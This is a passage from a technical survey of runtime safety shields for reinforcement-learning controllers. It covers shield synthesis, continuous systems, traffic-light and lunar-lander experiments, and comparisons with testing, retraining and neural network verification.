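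Ehlers (2019), in *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems*, notes that no maximally permissive strategy exists once the specification goes beyond safety. For example, if a rule requires the valve to open eventually, a shield could set any finite limit on the wait, and a longer limit would always be more permissive. But a shield with no limit would allow the valve to stay closed forever. Ehlers proposes a counter that decreases whenever the controller departs from a winning strategy. When it reaches zero, the shield enforces that strategy until the system reaches its goal, and then the counter starts again.

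### The experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four kinds of task on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. Most of the learners used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each command in each state. A deep Q-network makes these estimates with a neural network instead of a table.

| Task | Learner | What the shield prevents | Synthesis time |
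|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid with four bombs | Q-learning with a table | Crashes; more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 seconds |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | Q-learning with a table | Crashes into walls or the opponent | 0.6 seconds |
| Car driving around a block | Deep Q-network | Crashes into walls | 2 seconds |
| Submarine in the Atari game Seaquest | Deep Q-network | Running out of oxygen; surfacing too early without divers | Not given |
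| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA, a related method | Overflow, running dry and switching too soon | Under 1 second |

On both grids, only the learners without a shield received negative rewards. On the 9×9 grid, the learner given large penalties for unsafe commands instead of a shield never reached the maximum reward. The way the shield was attached mattered on the 15×9 grid, where the only learner to find the best path submitted three ranked commands and received no penalty for corrections. Learners that submitted a single command or received penalties settled on worse paths.

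The car task shows how coarse an abstraction can be. The car moves 3 pixels and turns at most 7.5 degrees per step, so its tightest circle has a radius of about 23 pixels. The shield's only input is which sides of the car are less than 60 pixels from a wall, a distance that leaves the car enough room to turn away. With a shield and no penalties, the car learned faster than it did without a shield and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

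The Seaquest network comes closest to a black box, because it read only the screen image and the researchers changed nothing but its forbidden commands. The shield prevented all violations of the two rules without changing the learner's performance. However, the shield received the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the game's simulator, whereas a shield on a real submarine would have to get them from sensors.

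In the water tank, learners with and without a shield all reached the best policy, but those with a shield did so much sooner.

These tasks are small, and for the two grids the researchers had an exact model of the environment. The shields were also active during training, so the results give only indirect evidence about adding a shield to a finished controller. Könighofer and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with a delivery drone, averaging over five training runs. Their shield treats a second drone as if it were trying to cause a collision. The shielded learner never violated the safety rule, while the unshielded one had many collisions before it learned to avoid them.

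### The cost of synthesis

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions in its graph. As with the 2015 shields, the size of the controller does not matter, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of variables in the abstraction. A junction with four queues, each capped at five cars, has 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations of queue lengths. Two such junctions together have about 1.7 million. The specification multiplies the total again, because a rule with a deadline needs a separate state for each second of waiting.

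Ehlers observes that computing a shield is in theory as hard as computing a whole controller, since a shield is itself a controller that enforces a specification. In practice it can be much easier, because the shield leaves optimization to the learner and its model covers only what matters for safety. Könighofer and colleagues write that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

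The worst-case time to compute one of Cano and colleagues' shields with memory grows as |S|ᵏ⁺¹·|A| for a rule of order k on a model with |S| positions and |A| commands. They reduce the work by solving the speed rules first and discarding every history that already fails them. On a vehicle grid of 471 by 121 positions, this cut synthesis time on a laptop from 48.1 to 19.1 seconds and memory use from 2,465 to 956 megabytes. On a slightly longer grid with looser limits, they could discard no histories, and none of their three programs finished within the 60-second limit.

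A shield computed in advance can also be too large to store, because it needs an entry for every reachable state. The 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues describes an alternative that analyzes only the next few steps while the system is running. This method has no upper limit on its computing time, so it suits plants that can safely wait for an answer, such as a robot that can stop, but not an aircraft in flight.

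### Continuous systems

The positions and speeds of real vehicles vary continuously, so the algorithm cannot go through the infinitely many states one by one. According to the 2022 survey, no algorithm can compute a maximally permissive shield for every system that mixes continuous motion with discrete switching. Researchers therefore either restrict themselves to simpler plants or accept shields that are stricter than necessary.

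The most direct approach is to divide the state space into cells and play the game on the cells. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion. Every tenth of a second, the player decides whether to hit the ball, which works only when the ball is at least four meters up. The grid has 1,300 intervals for velocity, 550 for height and two modes, or 1.43 million cells. Synthesis took 218 seconds. Many neighboring cells allow the same commands, so a second program could merge them into 2,972 regions, few enough for a simple onboard computer.

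A learner trained only to save effort never hit the ball and failed in all 10,000 test runs, while a learner trained under the shield failed in none. The shield needs these tests because the program finds the transitions between cells by simulating sample points, and may miss some of them.

A shield computed on a grid can forbid safe commands, because it allows a command in a cell only if the command is safe from every point in that cell. On a coarser grid, the shield for the ball forbids more commands, and the winning region may be empty. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) attributes much of this problem to grids that do not align with how the system moves, and changes the coordinates instead of refining the grid. For the ball, one can replace the height p with the mechanical energy 9.81p + v²/2, where v is the velocity. This energy stays constant while the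 ball is in the air, so each cell leads to fewer others.

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, treat an abstraction as lossy compression and derive a lower bound on its average error. For a system with n continuous variables and an abstraction with N cells, the bound on the squared error shrinks only as N^(−2/n). Halving the bound on the typical distance between the model and the real trajectory therefore takes 2ⁿ times as many cells, or 64 times as many for six variables. The result covers only deterministic systems without control inputs, but it suggests that better partitioning alone cannot avoid this growth in the number of cells.

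Barrier functions avoid the grid by describing a forward invariant set with a formula h that is zero or positive inside the set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) defines a forward invariant set as one that the system never leaves once it is inside. The winning region becomes such a set when a shield is active.

For the car near the cliff, let d be the distance to the edge and v the speed, with a maximum braking rate of 1. The function h = 2d − v² is zero or positive exactly when the car can still stop. If the car accelerates at rate a, h changes at the rate −2v(1 + a), which is zero under full braking. A filter can require that h never shrink faster than at the rate h, which gives the condition

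a ≤ (2d − v²)/(2v) − 1.

Eight units from the edge, a car at speed 2 may accelerate at a rate of up to 2, and a car at speed 3 at a rate of about 0.17. At speed 4, it must brake as hard as it can. The filter needs only this formula, but someone has to find a suitable h, which is much harder for a complicated plant. Könighofer and colleagues cite a method that makes the search easy by allowing only affine functions, whose graphs are flat, but the resulting shields are overly cautious.

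Reachability analysis computes the dangerous set, which contains all states from which the worst disturbance can force a failure within a time T, whatever the controller does. These correspond to the states that the game algorithm removes in its first rounds. Programs usually compute the set on a grid, which used to take minutes to hours. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, November 2026) reports times of 9 milliseconds for a pursuit problem with three variables and 16 milliseconds for one with four, on a single workstation graphics processor. At this speed, a robot can recompute the set in every control period, for example when the wind changes. The larger problem has 31 grid points per variable, or about a million cells, and each further variable would multiply the number of cells by 31 at the same resolution.

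For plants with more variables, researchers train a neural network to approximate the boundary of the dangerous set. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng and Sahin, 2026) does this for problems with up to 80 dimensions. The approximation can be wrong, so it provides no guarantee until somebody verifies it.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) adds this verification. The method trains a network to mark a safe region, then formally checks that a simple backup controller always keeps the system inside it. At run time, the shield predicts one step ahead, as some Simplex switches do, and the backup takes over for any step in which the controller's command would take the system out of the region. The controller can be any network, because the verification concerns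 only the safe region and the backup. On a small autonomous racing car, on a real circuit that was new to it, the shield prevented all violations. The proof assumes that the learned model of the car under the backup controller is exact throughout the safe region, but a model fitted to sampled data is only approximate.

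## Correcting faults that are not safety violations

A light that stays red forever breaks none of the three rules for the highway and farm road crossing. Red is allowed at every step, so a safety shield passes the command on each time while the queue grows. A controller can also make people wait longer than necessary by favoring one road or switching its lights at poor moments. These faults lie in the pattern of commands, since each command is permitted on its own.

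The traffic-light researchers of 2019 therefore stopped asking whether a command is wrong and asked what it costs.

### Two scores and a weight

The researchers use two scores, and lower is better for both. The behavior score charges the system at each step for the state of the plant. In most of their experiments the charge is

|(a₁ + a₃) − (a₂ + a₄)|,

where a₁ to a₄ are the numbers of cars waiting in the north, east, south and west queues. With five cars waiting on the north-south road and one on the east-west road, the charge is 4. The interference score charges 1 whenever the shield changes a command and 0 otherwise. Both scores are averages over an infinite run, so the interference score is the share of steps at which the shield intervenes.

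A designer specifies each score with a weighted automaton, which resembles the automata in a safety game but has a penalty on every transition. The automaton's state can record earlier steps, so the penalties can depend on them. For example, the first correction might have a penalty of 1 and each consecutive correction after it a penalty of 2, which favors short interventions.

A weight λ between 0 and 1 combines the scores into a single value to minimize, λ·Int + (1 − λ)·Beh. Suppose that leaving a command in place would add b to the behavior score, while replacing it would add 1 to the interference score. Replacing it gives the lower total if λ < (1 − λ)b, which means λ < b/(1 + b). For b = 1, λ has to be below 0.5, and for b = 4 it has to be below 0.8. A designer who trusts the controller therefore chooses a high λ, so that only a large improvement in the behavior score justifies a correction.

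At a real junction, one command affects the queues for many steps, so a program has to solve a game instead of evaluating commands one at a time like this.

### A game against the controller

In a safety game, the opponent decides what the plant does, and the controller does not appear. In the 2019 game, the abstraction is an MDP, so chance decides what the plant does, and the opponent is the controller. At each step the controller picks a command, the shield keeps or replaces it, and chance picks the next state. For example, if the north-south road gets a green light, one car leaves each of its two queues. Then each of the four queues either gains a car or does not, and all 16 combinations are equally likely.

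The value of a shield S is

val(S) = sup_χ E[λ·Int(r) + (1 − λ)·Beh(r)].

Here χ ranges over all controllers, r is the random infinite run that S and χ produce together in the abstraction, and E is the expected value. The supremum, sup, gives the worst case over all controllers. An optimal shield is one with the lowest possible value. As with the generic shields of 2015, the guarantee covers every controller, but it is now a bound on cost, because the expected cost in the abstraction cannot exceed val(S).

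The researchers admit that treating the controller as an adversary is crude, because a trained controller and the shield usually have similar objectives. A shield that is optimal against an adversary may not be the best one for a network that performs well most of the time. The formula also does not determine λ, so they tried different values in simulation.

The players of this game can play optimally without remembering earlier moves, so the finished shield is a lookup table with one entry for each combination of game state and controller command.

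When the researchers published their method, the fastest known algorithms for such games took exponential time in the worst case, and whether a polynomial-time algorithm existed was a long-standing open problem. It was solved in the autumn of 2026. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) reports an OpenAI algorithm from October that takes 2^O((log L)²) steps for an input of length L, only slightly more than polynomial. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) reached a similar bound by a different method. In late November, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) listed a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information. The shield game belongs to this class because the players take turns and see the whole state. As Soleymani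 and Farina explain, the main variants of these turn-based games reduce to one another in polynomial time, so an efficient algorithm for one of them also works for long-run averages.

This makes little immediate difference to shields. The 2019 program used strategy iteration, which starts from any strategy and keeps improving it. Strategy iteration takes exponential time in the worst case, but it usually stops after a few rounds, and the program computed the traffic shields in minutes. The main obstacle is still the number of states in the abstraction, because even a polynomial-time algorithm has to read the whole game. The algorithm of Lu and colleagues is polynomial only if the number of random positions stays fixed, and a traffic game has thousands of them.

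### Traffic lights in simulation

The researchers tested their shields in SUMO, a traffic simulator. In most experiments, a deep Q-network controlled the lights at two junctions. Its 16 inputs were the number of approaching cars and their accumulated waiting time for each of the four directions at each junction. Its output was one of the four combinations of lights. Training took about an hour and a half.

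The program computed a shield for one junction, and the researchers copied it to the other. The shield's table has 2,592 entries, which corresponds to six values for each of the four queues and two commands (6⁴ × 2), but the paper gives the range of each queue as 0 to 6, which would make 4,802 entries. The shield takes about 60 KB and the network about 3 MB.

The shield minimizes the imbalance between the two roads, but the researchers evaluated it by the total waiting time of all cars in the city. They chose the imbalance score by judgment, as a substitute simple enough for a small table. The proof of optimality therefore does not cover waiting time, which they wanted to reduce, and only the simulations show whether the substitute works.

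In traffic like that of the training runs, the shield's effect depended on λ. The shield never intervened when λ was 0.5 or higher. When λ was small, it intervened often and waiting times rose, because a table based on only four capped queue lengths directs traffic less well than the network. At around λ = 0.4, the network and shield together did better than the network alone. For most values of λ, the shield changed well under 10% of the commands.

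The gain was larger in rush-hour traffic, which the network had not been trained on. The researchers sent many more cars along the north-south road and raised the shield's penalty for cars waiting there. Waiting times fell for most values of λ below 0.7. The researchers found that changing the penalties helped more than making the abstraction more accurate by correcting its arrival probabilities.

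They also trained six controllers for a main road that meets two farm roads, varying the share of traffic that stayed on the main road from 65% to 90%. Without a shield, the controller trained at 90% beat the one trained at 65% in every test, including the test at 65%. An engineer who expected 65% and trained the controller to match would have picked the worse of the two. With a shield for λ = 0.4, the gap between the best and the worst controller shrank considerably, so the choice of training data mattered less.

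A shield can also add a task that the controller never learned. To give buses priority, the researchers kept the four-number state but used each number to record a bus's place in its queue. For example, (0, 3, 0, 0) means that a bus is third in line in the east. The penalty is the sum of the four numbers. With a small λ, buses moved faster and other traffic moved slower, and changing λ adjusted the degree of priority without retraining. In another test, a controller that minimized waiting across a city with four junctions let long queues form at some of them. The imbalance shield prevented these queues.

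### The light that stuck on red

The test of a liveness fault used the main road with two farm roads and a controller whose training had lacked variety. The controller ran well for roughly half the simulation, then got stuck in a state that kept the main road's light red. The number of waiting cars rose so steeply that the researchers plotted it on a logarithmic scale.

A repeat of the simulation used the imbalance shield from the earlier experiments. That shield has no rule about stuck lights and doesn't require that each road eventually get green. But when the light on the busier road stays red, the queue there grows, and the imbalance penalty grows with it until it outweighs the penalty for correcting the controller. The shield changed 20 commands during the run, and traffic kept flowing.

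The shield needed to make so few corrections because the controller recovered between them. The network has no memory, so its command depends only on the 16 numbers it reads. When the shield let cars through, those numbers changed to ones the network could handle. A controller with memory, or one that issued red for every input, would have needed correcting for much longer.

The test supports the claim that a shield can correct a fault nobody has diagnosed, since the researchers did not have to find out which inputs trapped the network or why. Finding the fault by testing would have required the right traffic and a run long enough to reach the bad state. However, the test covered only one faulty controller in a simulator, and the correction worked because the designers had chosen a score that rises when a light sticks. The bus shield would have assigned no penalty to the same fault on a day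 without buses. A designer who does not know the bug therefore still needs a good idea of how it would affect the plant.

The researchers caution that they assume nothing about how closely the abstraction matches the plant, so a score proved for the abstraction guarantees nothing about real traffic. This gap is harder to close for averages than for safety. A safety shield stays correct if its model allows more than the plant can do, but an average depends on how often each event happens. If cars arrive more often than every second step, the computed average no longer applies.

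An average over an infinite run is also unaffected by any finite part of it. If a traffic light sticks for an hour only once, the long-run average does not change, so even a perfect model would not guarantee any particular driver a green light.

### Deadlines

A designer who wants such a guarantee can replace "eventually" with a deadline and use an ordinary safety game. For example, the designer could require that neither road at the crossing stay red for more than ten steps in a row. Green can pass from one road to the other only after a step with both lights red. If the farm road has had nine red steps and the highway still has green, the shield must send red to both roads at the tenth step and green to the farm road at the eleventh, whatever the controller commands. Before the tenth step, the shield does not need to interfere to enforce this rule.

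A deadline can also make a specification impossible to satisfy. Both lights must be red whenever an emergency vehicle approaches, and the opponent in the game can send emergency vehicles for eleven steps in a row. The shield must then break either this rule or the deadline, so no shield can guarantee both. The designer has to assume a limit on emergencies or exclude those steps from the deadline. The original requirement, that each road eventually get a green light, needs only the assumption that emergencies do not continue forever.

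Choosing a deadline may be hard because a tight one makes the shield overrule good commands and a loose one allows long waits.

### Enforcing "eventually" without a fixed deadline

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) introduces shields, called STARs, that enforce liveness without a deadline in the specification. They cover all omega-regular properties, a large class of requirements on infinite runs that includes safety, liveness and combinations of the two. One such combination is that a warehouse robot must never drop a parcel and must eventually deliver it.

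No shield for liveness can be maximally permissive, so these shields use a strategy template, a set of local rules that describes infinitely many winning strategies. A program computes the template from the specification and the abstraction. This computation requires the possible transitions but not their probabilities, so the approach avoids one weakness of the 2019 shields.

The controller must supply a probability for each command, and the shield adjusts these probabilities by an amount that depends on an enforcement parameter γ:

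| Commands in the template | Requirement | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Never use them | Set the probability to zero |
| Co-live | Use them only finitely often | Subtract γ for each earlier use |
| Live group | If the states that offer them keep recurring, keep using at least one of them | Add γ for each visit to such a state since the last use |

The shield rescales the results so that they add up to 1, removes every command whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again. Then it draws a command at random from what remains.

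Suppose a light sticks on red, with γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. The controller gives red a probability of 1, and the live group contains the command "green". After c steps on red, green has a weight of 0.1c, so the probability of red is 1/(1 + 0.1c). After ten steps it is one half. After 190 steps it is 0.05, so the shield removes red and green becomes certain. The light almost always turns green much sooner, and the chance that it is still red after eleven steps is about 1.5%. With γ = 1, green becomes certain after 19 steps.

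The method thus has a deadline, which follows from γ, θ and the controller's probabilities. Unlike Ehlers's counter, which takes effect only when it runs out, a STAR increases the pressure gradually. An operator can also change γ during a run, for example raising it after an alarm so that a robot heads for a safe zone sooner. The weight λ of the 2019 shields stays fixed once the program has computed the table.

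Anand and colleagues prove that runs that start in the winning region satisfy the specification, either always or with probability 1, depending on the kind of template the program computes. They also prove that if a template contains only live groups, the designer can choose γ and θ to keep the expected average cost of interference below any ε > 0. Such a choice satisfies the specification only in a weak sense, because a very small γ can mean very long waits.

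The first experiments measured this trade-off. The researchers generated 383 grids for a robot whose policy earned the highest average reward, and required it to keep returning to a certain region. As γ increased, the robot visited the region more often and earned less. The loss was steeper when the region was far from the rewards. Making the policy more random overall also produced some visits, but they stayed very rare, while the shield could make them more frequent.

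No direct comparison with the 2019 shields exists because their program was not publicly available, but the newer method handles larger models. For a simulated kitchen where two agents cook soups, the graphs had 68,000 to 2.2 million states, and computing a shield for a million-state kitchen took about an hour. Designers can also add a goal during a run by combining its template with the existing one, as long as the system can still meet all the goals together from its current state. If a motor fails, the shield can treat the affected commands as unsafe.

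The last experiment used a simulated lunar lander. Its policy had learned to touch down safely, but not on the helipad, which appeared in a random place. The lander has eight continuous state variables. For the shield, the researchers used a grid of 60 by 60 positions and pretended that each command moves the lander by exactly one cell. They compared the results over 200 random starts:

| Controller | Landings on the helipad | Average steps to land there |
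|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| STAR | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield only kept the lander from leaving the area or coming down beside the helipad. It could block bad moves but could not steer the lander toward the goal, which may explain why its successful landings took longest. The STAR increased the probability of commands that lead toward the helipad, using a model that ignores speed, angle and momentum. The proof does not apply with a model this inaccurate, and the 87% also depends on a suitable choice of γ. For the lander, the template usefully guided a policy that could already land safely.

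## Shielding compared with debugging, retraining and verifying the controller

A shield leaves a faulty controller as it is. An engineer could instead find and repair the fault, retrain the controller, or try to prove that it never drives the plant into a bad state.

| Method | Needs | Main cost | What success proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and repair | A simulator, a way to recognize failures, access to the weights | Many test runs, especially when failures are rare | The controller handled the cases that the engineer tried |
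| Retraining | The training program, with better data or rewards | Training time and a new round of tests | Nothing beyond the new tests |
| Verifying the network | The weights, a model of the plant, a specification | Computing time after every change to the weights | This network meets the specification from the given starting states |
| Shielding | A model of the plant, a specification, a place between controller and plant | Computing time in advance and a check at every step | Every controller behind the shield meets the specification |

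Verification and shielding share a weakness, since both rely on proofs that assume the model and the specification are correct. Unlike a verification proof, which applies to one set of weights, a shield's proof does not depend on the controller's weights.

### Testing, repair and retraining

Testing is good at finding frequent faults but can miss rare ones. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Zhu, Magill and colleagues trained neural networks for 15 control tasks and simulated each network 1,000 times, with 5,000 steps per run. The network for a quadcopter failed 182 times, so 20 test runs would almost certainly have exposed a problem. The network for keeping four cars at safe distances from one another failed only 8 times, so there was about a 45% chance that 100 test runs would show no failure. Even after 1,000 runs without a failure, the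 failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

A failed test gives the engineer the sequence of states and commands that led to the failure. The engineer usually repairs the network by training it further on such cases, which adjusts its weights. This can make correct commands wrong, so the engineer has to rerun the old tests.

Training a new network from scratch took Zhu and colleagues only 15 to 20 minutes for each of their tasks, but their networks were small. Retraining also requires the training program, which the buyer of a finished controller may not have. Shi, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* that a shield is often the only workable remedy when retraining costs too much or a vendor withholds the network's parameters.

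### Verifying a network on its own

Verification can determine whether a network in a control loop ever reaches a bad state from any of the given starting states, which testing cannot do. Most research has worked on an easier problem that leaves out the plant, which is to check whether the network's output meets a condition for every input in a given set. One standard benchmark consists of 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the encounter, and the conditions define which advice is acceptable in which encounters.

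The set contains infinitely many inputs, so a tool computes bounds instead of trying them one by one. Starting from the range of the inputs, it works out a range that is sure to contain each neuron's value, layer by layer, through to the output. If every output in the final range is acceptable, the proof is complete. If not, the range may be too wide, so the tool divides the problem and tries again on each part. Many networks use neurons that output either zero or their input, and the tool can treat these two cases separately. With *n* such neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, but a good tool can usually rule out most of them without checking each one. Tools also search for a counterexample, an input that breaks the condition.

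Neural network verifiers have become powerful. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the condition in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The second-place tool solved 3,108, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. The competition grew from eight teams and 16 main benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven teams and 24 benchmarks in 2026.

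The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. But size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because even a large network can be easy to verify over a narrow range of inputs. The 94% success rate also partly reflects how the organizers chose the problems, since a benchmark entered the main track only if at least half of the participants voted for it.

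One of the 2026 benchmarks is still difficult for the tools. Its proposer took six image classifiers trained to be provably robust and used α,β-CROWN to check whether tiny changes to the pixels of a test image could change the answer. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, or 5%. The hardest network classified 85% of its test images correctly. The tool proved robustness for 60% of them and reached no answer for 14%.

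Verification tools also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. The worst tool did so 955 times, mainly because of a late programming error. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require proofs that another program can check. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its numbers, which can change the result in borderline cases.

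### Verifying the whole loop

To verify the loop, a tool starts from a set of possible states, bounds the commands the network could issue, then bounds the states that could follow, and repeats this for every control period. Each bound includes some states that the plant cannot reach, and these errors can accumulate.

A verification tool that stores only the range of each variable can fail to prove that even a one-line controller is safe. Suppose the state *x* starts between −1 and 1, the command is *u* = −*x*/2 and the next state is *x* + *u*. The state halves at every step, so the controller is safe. The tool stores that *x* is between −1 and 1 and *u* is between −0.5 and 0.5, but not that *u* depends on *x*, so it computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps, the computed range is about ±58, while the real state is within ±0.001. Any reasonable safety limit would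 lie inside the computed range, so the tool could not prove that the state stays within the limit.

Modern tools track much of this dependence, but they must still approximate when the network or the plant is nonlinear. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a competition in which four tools tried to verify 12 closed loops. In one loop, a network with three layers of 64 neurons must bring a drone with 12 state variables to a given altitude within five seconds. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it does. CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, needed almost an hour and had to divide the starting states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove it only for a range of starting values 100 times narrower. All three tools checked the same controller, so a tool's failure to prove a property is not evidence that the controller is faulty.

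Nobody has yet solved the benchmark in which one spacecraft docks with another, even though the plant has only four state variables, the network has only two layers of 256 neurons, and the controller appears to work in simulation. Sasaki and colleagues say the problem remains open because the speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance between the spacecraft.

All the networks in this competition are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The proofs cover at most 40 seconds of operation, whereas a shield computed from a winning region has no time limit. The tools reached essentially the same verdicts as in 2025, although one became much faster. Verifying whole control loops is therefore far behind verifying networks on their own.

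A proof for one version of the control loop can also be wrong for another, even if the network's weights are identical. In one benchmark, a network balances a pendulum and updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Three of the four tools verified it, but the fourth treated the network as reacting continuously and found a violation.

Retraining changes the weights, so the old proof no longer applies. Verifying the new network may be quick, as with the drone controller that CORA verified in 33 seconds. But a new network can take much longer to verify than the old one, even if both do the same job. Sasaki and colleagues compare two networks of the same size on a navigation task. CORA verified the one trained to tolerate uncertain readings in 2.3 seconds, but needed 412 seconds for the one trained in the ordinary way. A shield needs no new proof after retraining, because its guarantee covers every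 controller.

### A simpler program as the shield

Zhu and colleagues found that the network verifiers of 2019 were ineffective for complicated plants that run indefinitely, so they verified something simpler than the network and used it as a shield.

Their method starts with the finished network, which it uses only as an oracle: it supplies a state and observes the command. A search program looks for a short formula that gives similar commands and avoids unsafe states in simulation. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the search found

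P(η, ω) = −12.05η − 5.87ω.

This program pushes the pendulum back harder the further it leans and the faster it falls. It has two numbers instead of tens of thousands of weights, so it is much easier to verify.

The method next looks for a barrier function E for P, using the opposite sign convention from the car near the cliff. E must be positive in every unsafe state, be zero or negative in every starting state, and never increase while P is in control. If the solver cannot find such a function, the method shrinks the region of starting states and tries again. It then looks for another formula to cover the remaining starting states, and joins the formulas with "if" statements. One version of the pendulum, with a limit of 23 degrees, needed three formulas.

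At run time, P replaces any command that would make E positive at the next step. The researchers used the network to find P, but an engineer can replace the network and keep the shield. A very different network may trigger more interventions.

The shields prevented every failure in simulation. A selection of the results shows how much the number of interventions varied over the five million commands in each task:

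| Task | Failures without the shield | Interventions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven simpler tasks | 0 | 0 | 2.0% to 8.7% |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 3.2% |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Pole on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Oscillator with a filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

Zhu and colleagues describe the extra running time as a few percent, which is a fair description for most of the tasks but not for the oscillator. Even there, the shield changed less than 2% of the commands. About a quarter of those changes were unnecessary, because the search had given safety more weight than similarity to the network.

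If P is safe, an operator could drop the network and run P alone, but performance would suffer. The shielded network balanced the pole on the cart in 681 steps on average, while the program took 1,913. The network also helped the researchers find the program. When they tried to train a simple formula for the pendulum directly, with tight limits on its commands, the training failed, but they quickly found a safe formula once they had a network to imitate.

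The researchers also changed the plant after training. This matters in practice, because a machine may carry a heavier load or operate under stricter rules than its designers expected. They kept the old networks and computed new shields:

| Change | Failures without the shield | Interventions | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 8 | 239 seconds |
| Pendulum 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 8,748 | 581 seconds |
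| Pendulum 0.15 m longer | 76 | 7,060 | 483 seconds |
| New obstacle for a self-driving car | 203 | 108,320 | 392 seconds |

Training one of these larger networks took at least 1,500 seconds, so building a new shield was faster. For the car, however, the shield intervened more than 500 times for every failure of the unshielded network. The network had never learned to avoid that obstacle, so the shield had to do much of the steering. Retraining the car's network would probably be better in the long term.

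### Smaller shields and fewer interventions

Shi and colleagues compare shields by three standards. An effective shield prevents every violation, an efficient one uses little time and memory, and a permissive one rarely intervenes. They found Zhu and colleagues' shields effective but not efficient or permissive enough, and developed AEGIS as an alternative.

AEGIS also uses a simple linear formula K as its backup. At every step, it compares the network's command c with K's command and uses K's if the two differ by more than a threshold λ, instead of evaluating a long polynomial. For one pendulum, with the state written as before, the whole shield is K = −1.91η + 0.99ω and λ = 0.22.

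The researchers compared the two methods on eight systems, again with 1,000 runs each. The networks violated their specifications in 79 runs on average without a shield, and in none with either shield. AEGIS added less running time than the other shield (1.28 seconds compared with 2.76), used less memory (0.85 megabytes compared with 3.34) and intervened less often (313 times compared with 473). It also took less time to compute (112 seconds compared with 337), and this time hardly grew with the size of the network.

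Zhu and colleagues and AEGIS both report no violations, but AEGIS proves less. Zhu and colleagues prove that their switching rule is safe in their model. AEGIS verifies, using a linear approximation of the plant, that K is safe when K is in control, but it does not prove that every command within λ of K's command is safe. A search program chooses λ by running simulations and counting violations and interventions, so the absence of violations under AEGIS is a test result.

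The shield's benefit depends heavily on the choice of threshold. When Shi and colleagues replaced the search with random thresholds, violations rose to 117 per 1,000 runs, more than with no shield at all. Switching between two controllers can evidently be worse than using a mediocre one throughout.

### Looking ahead in Atari games

Zhu et al. and Shi et al. worked with plants that a few equations can describe. An old video game's rules are embedded in its code, and nobody has a convenient model of them. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig et al., 2021) instead uses the game's emulator, which can save a state, try a sequence of commands and return to the saved state.

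One study checked six of the best available agents against 42 safety properties for 31 games. Its checker followed every run that an agent could produce from each game's randomized starts, without analyzing the networks' weights. All six agents violated 24 of the properties. Only four were satisfied by all six, and an agent pressing random buttons also satisfied those more than half the time. Some agents stayed alive throughout a game, but many broke rules that need no planning, such as not walking out of bounds. The agents' high average scores had hidden these faults.

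The researchers then added a shield that, before each command, explores every combination of moves for a limited number of steps. It rules out commands that could lead to a violation within that limit and selects the remaining command that the agent scores highest. With the shield, all the agents satisfied all the properties that need no planning. The shield also corrected a few harder faults that had appeared only in some runs.

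A shield with limited look-ahead is easy to build, but it cannot guarantee safety for all time. Suppose a car that can brake at a rate of 1 approaches a cliff at speed 5 and is 11 units from the edge. If it brakes for three seconds, it travels 10.5 units and has not yet reached the edge, so a shield that looks three seconds ahead would classify braking as safe. But the car needs 12.5 units to stop, so it will go over the edge even if it keeps braking. The method works best where danger appears soon after a mistake, as when the chicken in the game *Freeway* is about to step in front of a car. It also needs a simulator that runs faster than the controlled system and predicts it exactly, which is rarely available for a physical machine, though it is easier to get for a game.

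### Ground collision avoidance

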